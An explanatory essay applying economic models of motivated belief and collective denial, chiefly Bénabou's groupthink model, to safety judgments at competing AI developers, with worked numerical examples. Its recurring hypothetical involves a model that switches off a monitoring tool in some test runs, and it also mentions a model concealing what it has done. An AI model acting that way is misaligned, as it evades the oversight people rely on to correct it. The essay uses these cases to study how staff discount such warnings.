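# Collective motivated beliefs about safety inside competing AI developers

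## What is a motivated belief about safety, and why might AI developers hold one?

A motivated belief is one that someone holds partly because it is pleasant or useful to hold, and not only because of the evidence. A patient who decides that a worsening symptom is nothing serious may have one, as may a homeowner who is sure that local prices can only rise. Psychologists have long studied such beliefs as wishful thinking or self-deception. Economists began studying them seriously in the 1980s, and some now treat beliefs as possessions. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe people as consuming their beliefs, investing in them and earning a return on them.

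The people who build a risky technology know more about it than almost anyone else, but they also have more reason to hope it is safe, so their opinion of its safety is hard to interpret. When an engineer at an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) feels calm about the next system, the calm may come from knowledge or from hope, and the engineer may be unable to tell which. One person's hopefulness matters little. It matters more when colleagues share it, because nobody is left to correct the error, and more still if rival companies share it too.

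In late 2026, the strongest models available to the public come from three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind, but they make the strongest models that anyone can download and run. All of these developers compete for customers, capital, computing power and researchers. They are also competing to build AI systems that can do most of the work of AI research, because they believe whoever has such systems first will improve faster than everyone else. Leaders of several of these companies warn in public that AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a weapon or by escaping human control. A developer whose staff judge the next model unsafe can stop to make it safer, but this gives rivals that continue more time to advance.

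### The beliefs at stake

"Optimism about safety" covers several different beliefs, and a person can hold one of them without the others. Four matter most inside a developer:

- This model is safe enough. The belief concerns one system and one decision, usually whether to release it or to let staff use it.
- Safeguards will be ready in time. Today's model may be harmless; the bet is that research on controlling much stronger models will finish before those models do.
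- This warning sign is minor. A test turns up something ugly, such as a model that conceals what it has done, and someone has to decide whether it is a quirk or a symptom.
- We are safer than our rivals. People who believe this often conclude that their company ought to stay in front.

None of these four beliefs is about the risk from AI as a whole, so a developer's public statement of alarm is weaker evidence of how it judges its own risk than it seems. Suppose five developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 18.5%. Now suppose the staff of one company judge the other four correctly but put their own company's risk at 1%. The estimate that governs their release decisions is then a quarter of the true figure. Their estimate of the overall danger falls only to 15.9%, so they will still sound worried in interviews.

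Most developers could, however, rate themselves safer than the typical rival without deceiving themselves. In a 1981 survey, 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) relays other economists' objection to treating such results as evidence of self-deception: if only bad drivers have accidents, then every good driver, and every bad driver who has been lucky so far, can reasonably think well of their own driving. The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose half of all developers are careful and never have a serious accident, while each careless developer has a 20% chance of one in a given year. After a year without a serious accident, a developer with no other information about itself should put the chance that it is careful at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%. On average, nine in ten developers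 will be in this position and can reach that estimate without any mistake in reasoning.

### One decision, six explanations

Suppose that two weeks before a release, testers report that a new model switched off a monitoring tool in four of a thousand trial runs. The manager in charge calls the result minor and releases the model on schedule. An outsider sees only the release, which could have resulted from very different states of mind.

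The manager may privately believe the model is dangerous and be lying to the board. Or the manager may have told the board the truth and gone ahead because most of the damage from a failure would fall on people outside the company. Economists call the second case moral hazard. It means knowingly taking a risk because others would bear much of the harm, and it doesn't require a false belief.

The manager may also sincerely think the result is minor and have done nothing wrong in reaching that view. The manager may have checked the four runs and found a fault in the test software, which would justify the confidence. Or the manager and the testers may honestly disagree, because the runs can be interpreted in more than one way and the manager, who has seen many strange test results come to nothing, starts from different assumptions.

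In the two remaining explanations, the belief itself is at fault. With a fixed cognitive bias, the manager makes an error that has nothing to do with wanting the release. For example, the manager might give too much weight to the fact that earlier models never touched the monitoring tool, just as someone might give too much weight to a bad record after a model had improved. With a motivated belief, the manager looks for a reason to discount the four runs because they threaten the schedule, but would have accepted equally thin evidence at once if it favoured the release.

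This last case differs from the others because the manager's belief would change if they no longer had a stake in the release, even if the evidence stayed the same. In a case of pure moral hazard or lying, their behaviour might change, but their private estimate of the danger would not. Honest disagreement, justified confidence and fixed bias would also remain. Real cases mix these. In *Groupthink*, a model of how denial spreads through organisations, Bénabou (2013) argues that moral hazard alone does not explain the corporate and financial disasters he reviews, because self-serving rationalisation so often accompanied it.

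Bénabou and Tirole describe some signs of motivated errors. The errors lean in the direction that suits the person, and challenging a cherished belief provokes anger, whereas someone who had merely miscalculated would welcome the correction. Intelligence does not protect people from these errors, so employing very clever people may not protect a company. In studies by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and co-workers, the people who scored highest on tests of numeracy and reflection were less prone than others to self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more prone to them on charged ones such as gun control and climate change.

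*The Economics of Motivated Beliefs* (Bénabou, 2015) illustrates how people maintain such beliefs with research on Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder for which a fully accurate genetic test exists. Emily Oster and co-workers followed 700 people who had a parent with the gene and had not taken the test. As symptoms worsened, clinicians' estimates of the probability of disease rose as high as 99%, but the patients' own estimates stayed near 40% on average, and at nearly every stage about 15% of them put their chance at zero. This is denial, in which people ignore bad news or explain it away instead of accepting it and acting on it, which is realism. Fewer than 5% ever took the test. Choosing not to find out in this way is called information avoidance. Those who stayed untested also acted on their beliefs, making much the same decisions about retirement, money and divorce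 as people with no risk at all.

A developer in denial would test for dangerous behaviour and then downplay the result, while one practising information avoidance would never commission the test. Bénabou describes another strategy, in which people act as if all were well and then treat their own behaviour as proof. For example, patients might take up strenuous exercise to convince themselves they are healthy. A developer might give a new model wide access to its internal systems and treat each week without trouble as a sign that the access was wise.

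### Why someone would want to believe it

The simplest motive is hope. People feel pleasure or dread now when they think about their future, and economists call this anticipatory utility. In the models, its weight is s. When s is zero, only the eventual outcome counts, so people have no reason to misread the news for comfort. A larger s, or a longer wait for the outcome, makes a grim but accurate belief more painful to live with. Staff at an AI developer may wait years to learn whether their safeguards were adequate, and many hold shares that they cannot easily sell. Bénabou and Tirole predict that people are more tempted to deceive themselves after bad news when they have a larger stake of this kind, in an asset that is hard to get rid of and worth more if the good news is true.

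Self-image can also motivate a belief about safety, even when no money is at stake. Molnar and Loewenstein, in *Thoughts and Players*, describe the satisfaction people take in believing themselves competent and morally good. For someone who joined a developer to help make powerful AI turn out well, much of that satisfaction depends on the product being safe. Concluding that a model they helped train is dangerous would also reflect badly on them. The same motive can favour caution, since an engineer who takes pride in finding flaws has a reason to keep looking for them.

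The remaining motive is persuasion. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a speaker who believes a claim shows no signs of lying. A developer's executives have to persuade investors, recruits, customers and regulators, and an executive who believes in the safety plan will present it more convincingly than one who doubts it. Confidence also helps people persevere with hard projects, so some of it may be good for the work.

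The need to persuade can bias people's judgment as they first read the evidence, as an experiment by Linda Babcock and co-workers showed in 1995. Pairs of subjects read the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident, one as the plaintiff's advocate and one as the defendant's, and earned money for predicting the judge's award correctly. Pairs who learned their roles before reading the file made predictions that were far apart and often failed to settle, but most of the gap disappeared when pairs learned their roles afterwards. A manager who opens a test report already knowing they will have to defend the release is in the same position as the subjects who learned their roles first. Such readers may simply remember the helpful passages better, without any wishful thinking. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, tried to rule out this explanation with an experiment described below.

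### Workers who refuse the safety equipment

The first economic model of motivated beliefs was about safety. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens asked why workers in dangerous jobs might turn down protective equipment that was worth its price. Molnar and Loewenstein stress that the workers in the model are rational and fully informed. They know that taking precautions would mean thinking about accidents, which is frightening, so they choose to believe the job is safer than it is and go without the precautions. In a retelling by FEE, an American free-market foundation, high wages draw people into the hazardous job, they convince themselves that it isn't hazardous, and they see no reason to buy safety equipment when it later comes on the market.

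A simplified example with invented numbers shows how denial can leave a worker better off. An accident would mean a loss of 100 for the worker and has a probability of 10%, so the expected loss is 10. Equipment that prevents it will go on sale in a year at a price of 4. Until then, a worker who knows the odds lives with dread, equivalent to a loss of 8. (Accidents during that year are left out because they affect realists and deniers equally.) The realist bears the dread and then buys the equipment, for a total loss of 12. The worker in denial feels no dread but doesn't buy the equipment, and so has an expected loss of 10. Denial leaves the worker better off whenever the dread is greater than 6, which is the expected loss from an accident minus the price of the equipment.

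If a law makes the equipment compulsory, the total falls to 4, and workers can keep the comfortable belief and still be protected. Akerlof and Dickens argued similarly that safety legislation helps people who would otherwise make bad choices later because of what they have decided to believe.

For an AI developer, the equipment would be something like a slower release, or a monitoring system that takes computing power away from the product. But the factory worker suffers all the harm from an accident, while most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. If the worker bore only 30% of the accident's cost, an expected loss of 3, even a worker who judged the risk accurately would refuse to pay 4 for the equipment. This refusal would be moral hazard, though it would look the same as denial to an observer.

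The story fits real workers imperfectly. Econlib, an economics reference site, describes a survey of 496 workers in which the share who considered their jobs dangerous rose with the injury rate of their industry; in the safest industries, such as women's outerwear, only 24% did. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* reports a similar finding by the economist Kip Viscusi, and adds that workers who saw the risks earned higher wages for bearing them. Yet the same work describes people who take jobs without fully understanding the dangers, learn from experience, and quit if the experience is bad enough. A correlation also shows only that workers rank jobs in roughly the right order, and they could all still be underestimating the risk. And people can learn from factory injuries because they are frequent, but they can't learn the same way from a catastrophe that has never happened.

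### What the experiments found

The best-known laboratory evidence concerns how people respond to good and bad news about themselves. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) asked subjects how they thought they ranked within a group on intelligence and on looks, told them whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member, and asked again. After good news, subjects' revisions roughly followed Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should move a probability. After bad news, their revisions were erratic and depended little on the strength of the evidence, and they were also reluctant to learn more. On a neutral question, the direction of the news made no difference.

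In a larger and cleaner test, Mobius and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ quiz, asked each for the probability of having scored in the top half, and then sent each of them four signals, each of which was correct 75% of the time. A student who starts at 50% and receives one good signal should move to 75%. On average, students moved only 35% as far as they should have, which would take that student to about 59%. They also moved 15% further after good signals than after bad ones. Students who received two good signals and two bad ones should have ended where they began, because the signals cancel exactly, but they finished significantly more confident. About 10% of all subjects were willing to pay to avoid hearing their true result, and unconfident students were the most likely to do so.

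Two checks suggest that this bias was more than difficulty with probabilities. Students who had done well on the quiz were just as biased as those who had done badly. Students also followed Bayes' rule much more closely when judging a robot's score instead of their own.

Judging whether a machine is safe is very different from judging IQ, and an experiment by Mayraz offers a closer comparison. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and paid them for predicting a later price accurately. He also made half of them "farmers", who received extra money if the price turned out high, and half "bakers", who received extra if it was low. The predictions had nothing to do with the students' own abilities, both groups saw the same charts, and neither had to argue for a position. Farmers still predicted higher prices than bakers, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than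 once in 5,000 experiments. The bias was larger on charts that students found hard to read.

Mayraz then raised the maximum reward for accuracy from £1 to £5, and the bias did not shrink. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's model, the leading account of belief as a trade-off between comfort and error, predicts that it should have dropped to a fifth of its size. The result also counts against other theories in which people weigh the harm a false belief could do, including Akerlof and Dickens' model and those of Bénabou and Tirole. But £5 is a small sum, and nobody knows whether the finding carries over to decisions worth billions. If it does, raising the penalty for mistakes will do little to reduce a developer's optimism, and better evidence will do more.

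In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) asked participants to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were significantly less accurate with the threatening patterns. This resembles the worry that AI developers will fail to recognise warning signs.

Other results are less favourable to the theory. An early study with 78 subjects found no biased updating about their own performance. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) tested news that is pleasant but not particularly useful to the reader, such as a fall in childhood cancer deaths. Subjects rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7, so a bias towards good news much larger than one point is unlikely. Psychologists also disagree about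 the asymmetry. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported it even for neutral life events, which would make it an artefact of the method, but Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot failed to reproduce that result a year later. The economist Kozakiewicz judges the evidence on asymmetric updating inconclusive, with experiments showing optimism, pessimism or no effect, and attributes some of the disagreement to studies that lack a proper control condition. Batmanov and Grigoryeva, writing for the Institute for Replication, which re-examines published studies, also call the findings mixed, even where self-esteem is at stake.

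So the claim that people generally accept good news and discount bad news is less well supported than its fame suggests. There is better evidence that a personal stake biases judgment, and the null result on cancer deaths does not contradict it, because those subjects had no stake in the answer. Staff at an AI developer do have a stake, but they differ from students playing for a few pounds, and none of these experiments shows how large the bias would be among specialists who argue about the evidence every day.

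An equation that Mayraz (2008) proposed in *Priors and Desires* gives some idea of where to expect it. Let A be the event that a model is dangerous and B that it is safe, with payoffs a and b to the person judging:

ln [π(B)/π(A)] = ln [p(B)/p(A)] + ψ(b − a)

Here p is the probability that the evidence supports, π is the probability the person ends up believing, and ψ measures how strongly payoffs affect belief. If a person's stake and temperament make ψ(b − a) equal 1, the odds of safety are multiplied by about 2.7. When the evidence supports a 50% chance of danger, that person believes the chance is about 27%. A 10% chance becomes about 4%. A chance of one in a thousand also shrinks by nearly two thirds, but this is less than a tenth of a percentage point. The distortion is largest in absolute terms when the evidence is roughly balanced, and evidence about AI systems that nobody has built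 before is rarely decisive.

Mayraz's equation also allows for pessimists, who have a negative ψ and lean towards believing whatever would hurt them. A critic with a positive ψ can overestimate danger too, if their standing would rise when the AI model proved dangerous. In that case b − a is negative, and with ψ(b − a) at −1, a 10% chance of danger becomes 23% in the critic's estimate.

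## How can a group of rational people ignore bad news together?

In the early 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis studied a series of American foreign-policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs landing, the Cuban missile crisis and the escalation of the Vietnam War. The groups whose decisions ended badly shared a set of features he called groupthink. Bénabou lists Janis's eight symptoms. Members felt invulnerable, explained warnings away together, took their own morality for granted and stereotyped outsiders. They put pressure on dissenters, kept their own doubts quiet and believed that everyone agreed. Some appointed themselves "mindguards" and shielded the rest from unwelcome information.

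Janis thought groupthink arose only under certain conditions. *Partisan Confidence Model for Group Polarization* (2021) mentions a cohesive group, isolation from contrary views and the lack of an impartial leader. It adds that a later theory, the "ubiquity model", drops these conditions and expects groupthink in everyday groups too. Other researchers have criticised Janis's account of the episodes. A list of symptoms also doesn't explain why intelligent people would behave this way, or why some close-knit teams acknowledge bad news. Bénabou built his 2013 model to explain this, and it covers every symptom except the mindguards. The group members in his model are rational, nobody bullies them, and they all see the same bad news.

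### The shared project

The model has three dates. At the first, everyone in a group working on a joint project sees the same good or bad news about its value. Each person then responds to bad news with realism or denial, which here includes forgetting it. This choice need not be conscious. At the second, each person decides whether to put effort into the project and, until the project ends, feels hope or dread about the outcome. Everyone receives their payoff at the third.

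In an AI developer, effort can stand for pressing on, which means scaling a model up or releasing it. The alternative is holding back, which means stopping to make the system safer. Let e_i be 1 if person i presses on and 0 if they hold back, and let e_others be the average of the same number among their colleagues. Each person's payoff is then

θ[α e_i + (1 − α) e_others]

The example in this section uses invented values for a team of four.

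| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| θH | Expected value of pressing on rather than holding back, after good news | 1 |
| θL | The same, after bad news | −1 |
| q | Probability that the news is good | 0.8 |
| α | Weight of a person's own action in their payoff; colleagues' actions have the weight 1 − α | 0.25 |
| c | Personal cost of the effort of pressing on | 0.1 |
| s | Weight of anticipatory utility, the hope or dread felt while waiting | varies |
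| m | Direct cost of denial, such as avoiding certain people or suppressing a worry | 0 |
| δ | Weight of a payoff one date later, with 1 meaning no discount for delay | 1 |

With these values, all four people share equally in the results of the team's work. After bad news, each person who continues causes every member, including themselves, to lose 0.25. For a developer's staff, this loss might be a drop in the value of their shares, damage to their reputation, or guilt. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that they care about it or suffer from it.

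Anyone who accepts the bad news will hold back, because pressing on would bring them 0.25 in damage and take 0.1 in effort. Someone who has heard no news will press on. They expect the project to be worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and their own contribution brings them a quarter of that, or 0.15, which exceeds the 0.1 in effort. The model therefore contains no moral hazard, because people press on after bad news only if they have managed not to believe it.

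### Why colleagues' errors make bad news harder to accept

Suppose the bad news has arrived, and a share λ of a person's colleagues are realists. If the person is a realist too, they hold back, but they still suffer from whatever the others do. If they deny the news, they add a mistake of their own but get to feel hopeful. Subtracting the realist's total utility from the denier's gives the gain from denial:

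−m − δ[c − (δ + s)αθL] + δ s r[(θH − θL) + (1 − α)λθL]

Here r is the denier's later confidence that the news was good. The first term is the direct loss from denial, the second is the loss from mistakenly continuing, and the third is the comfort of believing that all is well.

Colleagues' choices affect this expression only through the term (1 − α)λθL, which shrinks towards zero as colleagues move from realism to denial. When θL is negative, the term is negative, so the gain from denial rises as more colleagues ignore the news. When θL is positive, the gain falls as they do so. Denial therefore encourages more denial when it harms others and discourages it when it benefits them, which Bénabou calls the Mutually Assured Delusion (MAD) principle.

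Rational people can ignore bad news together because their colleagues' behaviour changes what the news means. Accepting it on a team of realists means accepting that the project will stop, which is only disappointing. If the rest of the team are deniers, it also means accepting that three people are about to do damage that nobody will prevent. In the example, that prospect lowers a realist's payoff by 0.75 before they have done anything themselves. Ignoring the news spares them the dread of this loss but doesn't prevent it.

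Bénabou's model leaves out the more familiar explanations of group error. Everyone sees the same news, so nobody can learn more about it by watching the others. Each person's effort adds separately to the payoffs, so a colleague's effort doesn't make one's own more productive, and nobody gains from agreeing with the majority. People's beliefs become linked only because their errors hurt one another. Bénabou shows that contagion would be stronger if efforts did reinforce each other, because a deluded person would lose less by pressing on alongside others doing the same.

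### Two stable outcomes from the same news

When s = 0.3, denial leads a person to press on by mistake, which always brings them a material loss of 0.35: 0.1 in effort and 0.25 as their own share of the damage they do. The comfort they get from denial depends on their colleagues.

On a team of realists, someone who accepts the bad news looks forward to a payoff of 0, while someone who convinces themselves that the news was good looks forward to 1. Weighted by s, the difference is 0.3, which is less than 0.35, so realism is the better choice.

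On a team of deniers, someone who accepts the news expects to lose 0.75. A habitual denier expects to gain 0.6 rather than 1, because people who know they explain bad news away can't fully trust their impression that the news was good. The difference is now 1.35, or 0.405 after weighting. This is more than 0.35, so denial is the better choice.

| Total utility after bad news, with s = 0.3 | Colleagues are realists | Colleagues are in denial |
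|---|---|---|
| Person is a realist | 0 | −0.975 |
| Person is in denial | −0.05 | −0.92 |

Everyone is much better off when the whole team is realistic, but no member of a team in denial can bring this about alone. One person who faces the facts spares the team some damage but lives with dread as a result. Collective denial is therefore an equilibrium, in which each person ignores the news because the others do. Collective realism is also an equilibrium, and which of the two a team is in depends on what its members expect of each other, not on the payoffs. Two developers with the same evidence and incentives could therefore have opposite cultures.

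The same comparison gives the general thresholds. Collective realism is stable as long as s is no higher than

(m/δ + c − δαθL) / θH

and collective denial is stable once s is at least

(m/δ + c − δαθL) / [αθL + q(θH − θL)]

In the example, these values are 0.35 and about 0.26, and both outcomes are possible when s is between them. When s is 0.3, realism becomes more attractive if everyone takes in bad news more than about 58% of the time, and breaks down below that tipping point.

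The two outcomes can coexist only if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The left side is the hope that habitual deniers lose because they can't fully trust good news. In the example it is 0.4, the drop from 1 to 0.6. The right side, 0.75, is the loss that colleagues in denial cause, which a person can avoid thinking about by joining them in denial. If the left side is larger, each value of s leads to a single outcome.

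Now let α be 1, so that each person bears only the results of their own actions. The material loss from a mistake rises to 1.1, and the person stays realistic as long as s is at most 1.1. Someone with an s of 0.5 would always face bad news when working alone but never when working in this team. Part of the change occurs because colleagues absorb three quarters of the damage from each person's mistake, which lowers the threshold for realism from 1.1 to 0.35. The rest comes from contagion, because once the others are in denial, an s of only 0.26 is enough to keep a person in denial too.

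### When shared optimism helps

Optimism despite bad news is often valuable, and Bénabou calls the valuable kind group morale. It arises when θL is positive, meaning the group would still benefit if everyone kept going, even though no individual would find the effort worthwhile. His examples include sports teams, political mobilisation and ordinary mortgage lending in a mild recession.

Suppose θL in the example is 0.2 instead of −1. After bad news, each person's effort lowers their own payoff by 0.1 and adds 0.05 to every team member's payoff, including their own. If all four are realists, they hold back and get nothing. If all four ignore the news, each loses 0.1 and gains 0.2, so their mistake leaves them better off. But this kind of denial is self-limiting, because a realist with three optimistic colleagues can expect 0.15 from their efforts, which makes the bad news easier to accept.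 It can still be common, since mistakes in this version do so little harm to the person making them that the whole team is in denial once s reaches about 0.07.

A laboratory experiment supports the idea that optimism can be useful to a team. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, used easy and hard quizzes to raise or lower subjects' confidence in their own ability before a team task. Overconfident subjects worked harder and free-rode less, and their teams earned more. But effort always helped in this task, which had no equivalent of a negative θL, so the experiment is evidence about morale and doesn't show when optimism becomes dangerous.

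Bénabou points out that "can-do" optimism helps people start a business, when persistence benefits everyone involved, but becomes dangerous once the organisation has grown and takes on ventures with much higher stakes. An AI developer may go through this change without replacing any of its staff. When its models can do little harm, a team that dismisses discouraging results may simply be persistent. If the same team dismisses a warning about a model that could cause serious damage, θL is negative and the habit of dismissing bad news spreads for a different reason.

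The mechanism can also produce fatalism. If a crisis is so bad that even a good response leaves everyone worse off than if the crisis had never happened, a group may deny the crisis and do nothing. Bénabou mentions global warming denial as an example. Again, there can be two stable outcomes, one in which people act and one in which they ignore the crisis together.

### What makes a group more prone to denial

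Collective denial is more likely when people's fortunes depend more on one another. In the example, the two outcomes can coexist once α falls below 0.6, and both thresholds fall as α falls further. Bénabou offers 1 − α as a more practical measure of what Janis called cohesiveness. It is high where people can't easily leave or sell their stake, perhaps because their savings are in company shares or their skills are useful to only a few employers. Teams whose members care about one another's welfare are also more at risk, because that concern raises 1 − α. The basic model treats all members alike, but in a hierarchy, where a manager's mistakes hurt the staff much more than theirs hurt the manager, the staff tend to follow the manager's view.

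A bigger prize also makes realism less stable. If θH doubles to 2, realism remains stable only up to an s of 0.175, half the earlier figure, because the good outcome is much more pleasant to believe in. Raising q, the probability of good news, from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the threshold for denial from 0.26 to about 0.23 and leaves the threshold for realism unchanged. Since q can reflect earlier successes, a run of them makes denial easier to sustain without making honest teams less stable.

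Worse news strengthens realism in a group that already faces facts, because mistakes do more harm and members have no deluded colleagues to fear. In a group in denial, it has two opposing effects. Pressing on by mistake now harms each member more, which favours facing the truth, but colleagues will also do more damage, which makes the truth more frightening to admit.

Suppose θL falls from −1 to −1.5. Each member then loses another 0.125 from their own mistake. The gap between what a denier and a realist look forward to also widens by 0.275, which gives the denier another s × 0.275 in comfort. The added comfort exceeds the added loss only if s is above about 0.45. When denial itself carries no penalty (m = 0), groups near the threshold for denial have an s of only about 0.26, so the added loss is larger and the threshold rises to 0.29. A group with an s of 0.28 could have stayed in denial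 under the milder news, but now has to face the worse news.

If m is 0.4, denial takes more work, so only people who feel hope and dread strongly will attempt it. The threshold for denial is then 0.556 under the milder news and 0.538 under the worse news. A group with an s of 0.55 can therefore only be realistic under the milder news, but may also settle into denial under the worse news. It can still be realistic under the worse news, and if everyone expects realism of everyone else, that realism is more secure than it was under the milder news.

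Bénabou says that fear dominates when fates are closely tied or the prior is high. Under the model's own assumptions, this cannot happen when m is zero. In the example, m has to be above about 0.26, more than twice the cost of the effort itself. Frightening evidence drives a group deeper into denial only if denial is hard work, so this should not be the default expectation for an AI developer. The model gives more reason to expect that worse news will help.

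Bénabou considers groups most prone to collective delusion when they work on new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but carry a small chance of catastrophe. If bad news comes only 5% of the time and θL is −5, denial becomes stable at an s of about 0.30, while realism stays stable up to 1.35. Both outcomes are therefore possible over a range more than ten times as wide as before. In such a group, the outcome depends almost entirely on the habits members have already formed rather than on the payoffs.

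### Conformity and herding

Groups can also go wrong because people are afraid to speak. An engineer may think a model is dangerous but keep quiet in front of the boss. Bénabou argues that people who conform out of fear should still act on their real opinions in private. But he cites a study by Cheng and co-workers of mid-level managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. These managers were more likely than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries to buy a house for themselves at the peak, and slower to sell as prices fell. Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in the company's own stock, and most never moved out of it, though they could have at nearly any point.

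This is good evidence that the people involved believed what they said. It is weaker evidence that they got the belief from each other, since people who were already enthusiastic about housing may have been more likely to work in mortgage finance. Fear of speaking up also does not explain why leaders ignored warnings they received in private, such as the memo Enron vice-president Sherron Watkins sent to chief executive Ken Lay.

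A group may also ignore bad news through herding, in which people with different private information watch what others do and reasonably follow them, even when the crowd is wrong. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who act repeatedly and observe one another's actions. With normally distributed signals, a group of any size that learns this way eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their private information directly. Sharing information would therefore help with herding, but it would not help Bénabou's team, whose members have all read the same report. A developer could have both problems, and they could be told apart by finding out whether people who had the full test results were as relaxed as those who had only heard about them.

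Bénabou wrote in 2013 that no one had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market. He supported the model with case studies, financial data and experiments on individuals. In his slides on the model, he suggests testing it by varying the payoffs in experiments. This would be a demanding test because, under the model, the effect of colleagues' denial on a person's own beliefs should reverse when the colleagues' errors go from harmful to helpful. If people simply liked agreeing with others, the effect would not reverse.

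### Can rational people fool themselves?

It may seem impossible for a rational person to hide something from themselves. In the model they manage it only in part. By the second date, people no longer have direct access to the original news, just their own impression of it, and they know how often they distort bad news. If a person takes in bad news with probability λ, then an impression that the news was good should leave them with the confidence

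r = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)]

With q at 0.8, someone who always faces bad news can trust a good impression completely. Someone who faces it half the time should be about 89% confident, and someone who never faces it should be 80% confident, as if they had heard nothing. Denial stops bad news from lowering their confidence, but it can't raise their confidence above 80%, and it also stops genuine good news from reassuring them.

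So a person in complete denial still thinks there is a 20% chance that the news was bad, and continues because the odds look acceptable. Staff who admit to a real chance of disaster may still be in denial, because they could have started with that estimate and failed to raise it when the evidence got worse.

The model also works only if people can forget or misremember bad news, and memory experiments suggest that they can. In research by Chew and co-workers that Bénabou describes in his 2015 lecture, subjects answered questions from an IQ test. Two months later, they were paid to recall correctly whether they had got each question right, got it wrong or never seen it. Remembering a wrong answer as right was six times as likely as the reverse. For questions they had never seen, 56% of subjects "remembered" giving a correct answer and 9% a wrong one.

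Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. In *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, Bénabou (2021) reports a study by Huffman, Raymond and Shvets of 239 managers who each ran a food and drink store and competed every quarter for large bonuses. When asked about a recent quarter, 68% remembered a better rank than they had achieved, even though they were paid for accuracy and knew the researchers had the true figures. The managers who remembered their results too favourably also tended to be too optimistic about the next quarter.

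Both studies concern people's memories of their own performance. A developer keeps its test reports, and an engineer is unlikely to forget that a model switched off a monitoring tool. The engineer is more likely to remember the event but dismiss its significance, for instance by attributing it to a problem with the test software. Bénabou's model treats forgetting and reinterpreting as equivalent because both leave the person with the same belief, but the memory experiments support forgetting more directly than reinterpreting.

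### Must people be so sophisticated?

The people in the basic model correct for their own biases and accurately predict how everyone else will respond to news. Real people do neither reliably, and Bénabou allows for this with a measure of sophistication, χ, which multiplies the (1 − q)(1 − λ) in the formula for r. People correct fully for their own biases when χ = 1 and completely believe their rosy impressions when χ = 0.

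Naivety makes collective denial easier. In the example, denial becomes stable at s = 0.20 instead of 0.26, because naive deniers look forward to 1 instead of 0.6. The threshold for realism is still 0.35, so both outcomes are possible over a wider range of s.

People don't need to predict each other's thinking either. In an extension of the model, Bénabou lets them assume that their colleagues will respond to bad news as they did last time. They only need to notice that others are pressing on and that this worsens their own prospects.

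Suppose a large group of naive people face the payoffs from the example, with s spread evenly among them from 0.15 to 0.40. At first they all expect one another to respond sensibly. When bad news comes, only the 20% with an s above 0.35 deny it. The next time, the others expect that 20% to press on, so more people deny the news and the total rises to 38%. The time after that it is 51%, and it eventually settles at two thirds. Most of those who end up in denial would have faced the facts if their colleagues had.

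### Is the pleasure of hope essential?

If s, the weight people place on anticipatory feelings, is zero, nobody in the basic model denies anything. Bénabou acknowledges that beliefs must play some unusual role, because people who care only about outcomes never lose by knowing more, however closely their efforts are linked. Another version of his model gives them a different role. People in it have perfect memories and no anticipatory feelings, but they prefer to learn their fate later rather than sooner. Contagion then works through avoiding information. When colleagues' ignorance adds to the risks a person faces, that person also becomes less willing to find out.

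Mayraz found that paying people more for accuracy did not reduce their bias. This is a more serious problem, because Bénabou's thresholds assume that people deny less when mistakes do them more harm. If the finding holds for large decisions, the thresholds are unreliable. Denial could still be contagious, however. In Mayraz's proposed equation, bias depends on how much better off a person would be if the good possibility were true, and colleagues in denial widen that difference by making the bad possibility worse.

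In the example, a realist's payoff differs by 1 between good and bad news when colleagues are realistic, and by 1.75 when they are in denial. Suppose that ψ, the strength of the bias in Mayraz's equation, is 1 and that the evidence supports a 50% chance that the bad possibility is true. The person would estimate that chance at 27% with realistic colleagues and at 15% with colleagues in denial. More realistic colleagues would therefore reduce the bias, although a higher penalty for mistakes would not.

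## How does optimism spread inside one company?

Unlike the team of four equals in the last section, a company has a boss, chooses whom to hire, and can lose people who leave. The boss can change what the staff believe, but hiring and resignations can make a company more optimistic without anyone changing their mind.

### Following the leader

Bénabou extends his model to hierarchies by letting each person's decision affect each colleague differently. Suppose that, after bad news, an engineer gets a payoff of a if the manager presses on and b if the manager holds back. If a is less than b, the manager's denial makes denial more attractive to the engineer, and this effect grows with the loss, b − a. This is the MAD principle for two people. The effect need not be equally strong in both directions, because workers can lose their jobs when managers invest too optimistically, while managers lose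 little when workers try harder than the facts justify.

When this imbalance is large, Bénabou's Proposition 4 gives only one equilibrium for some range of s, and it depends on the manager's s, not the staff's. If the manager always faces bad news or always denies it, the staff do the same. The staff influence the manager only when both sides are in partial denial, sometimes accepting bad news and sometimes not. The result also holds for many workers under one manager, and Bénabou expects it to extend to companies with several layers of management.

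Suppose that an engineer in the four-person example has one manager instead of three colleagues, and that the manager's decision to press on brings the engineer 0.75 after good news and −0.75 after bad news. With s still at 0.3, the calculation gives the same results as before, so the engineer does better by facing bad news under a realistic manager and by denying it under a manager in denial. The team of equals could have settled into either realism or denial, but here the manager's attitude determines which one the engineer chooses.

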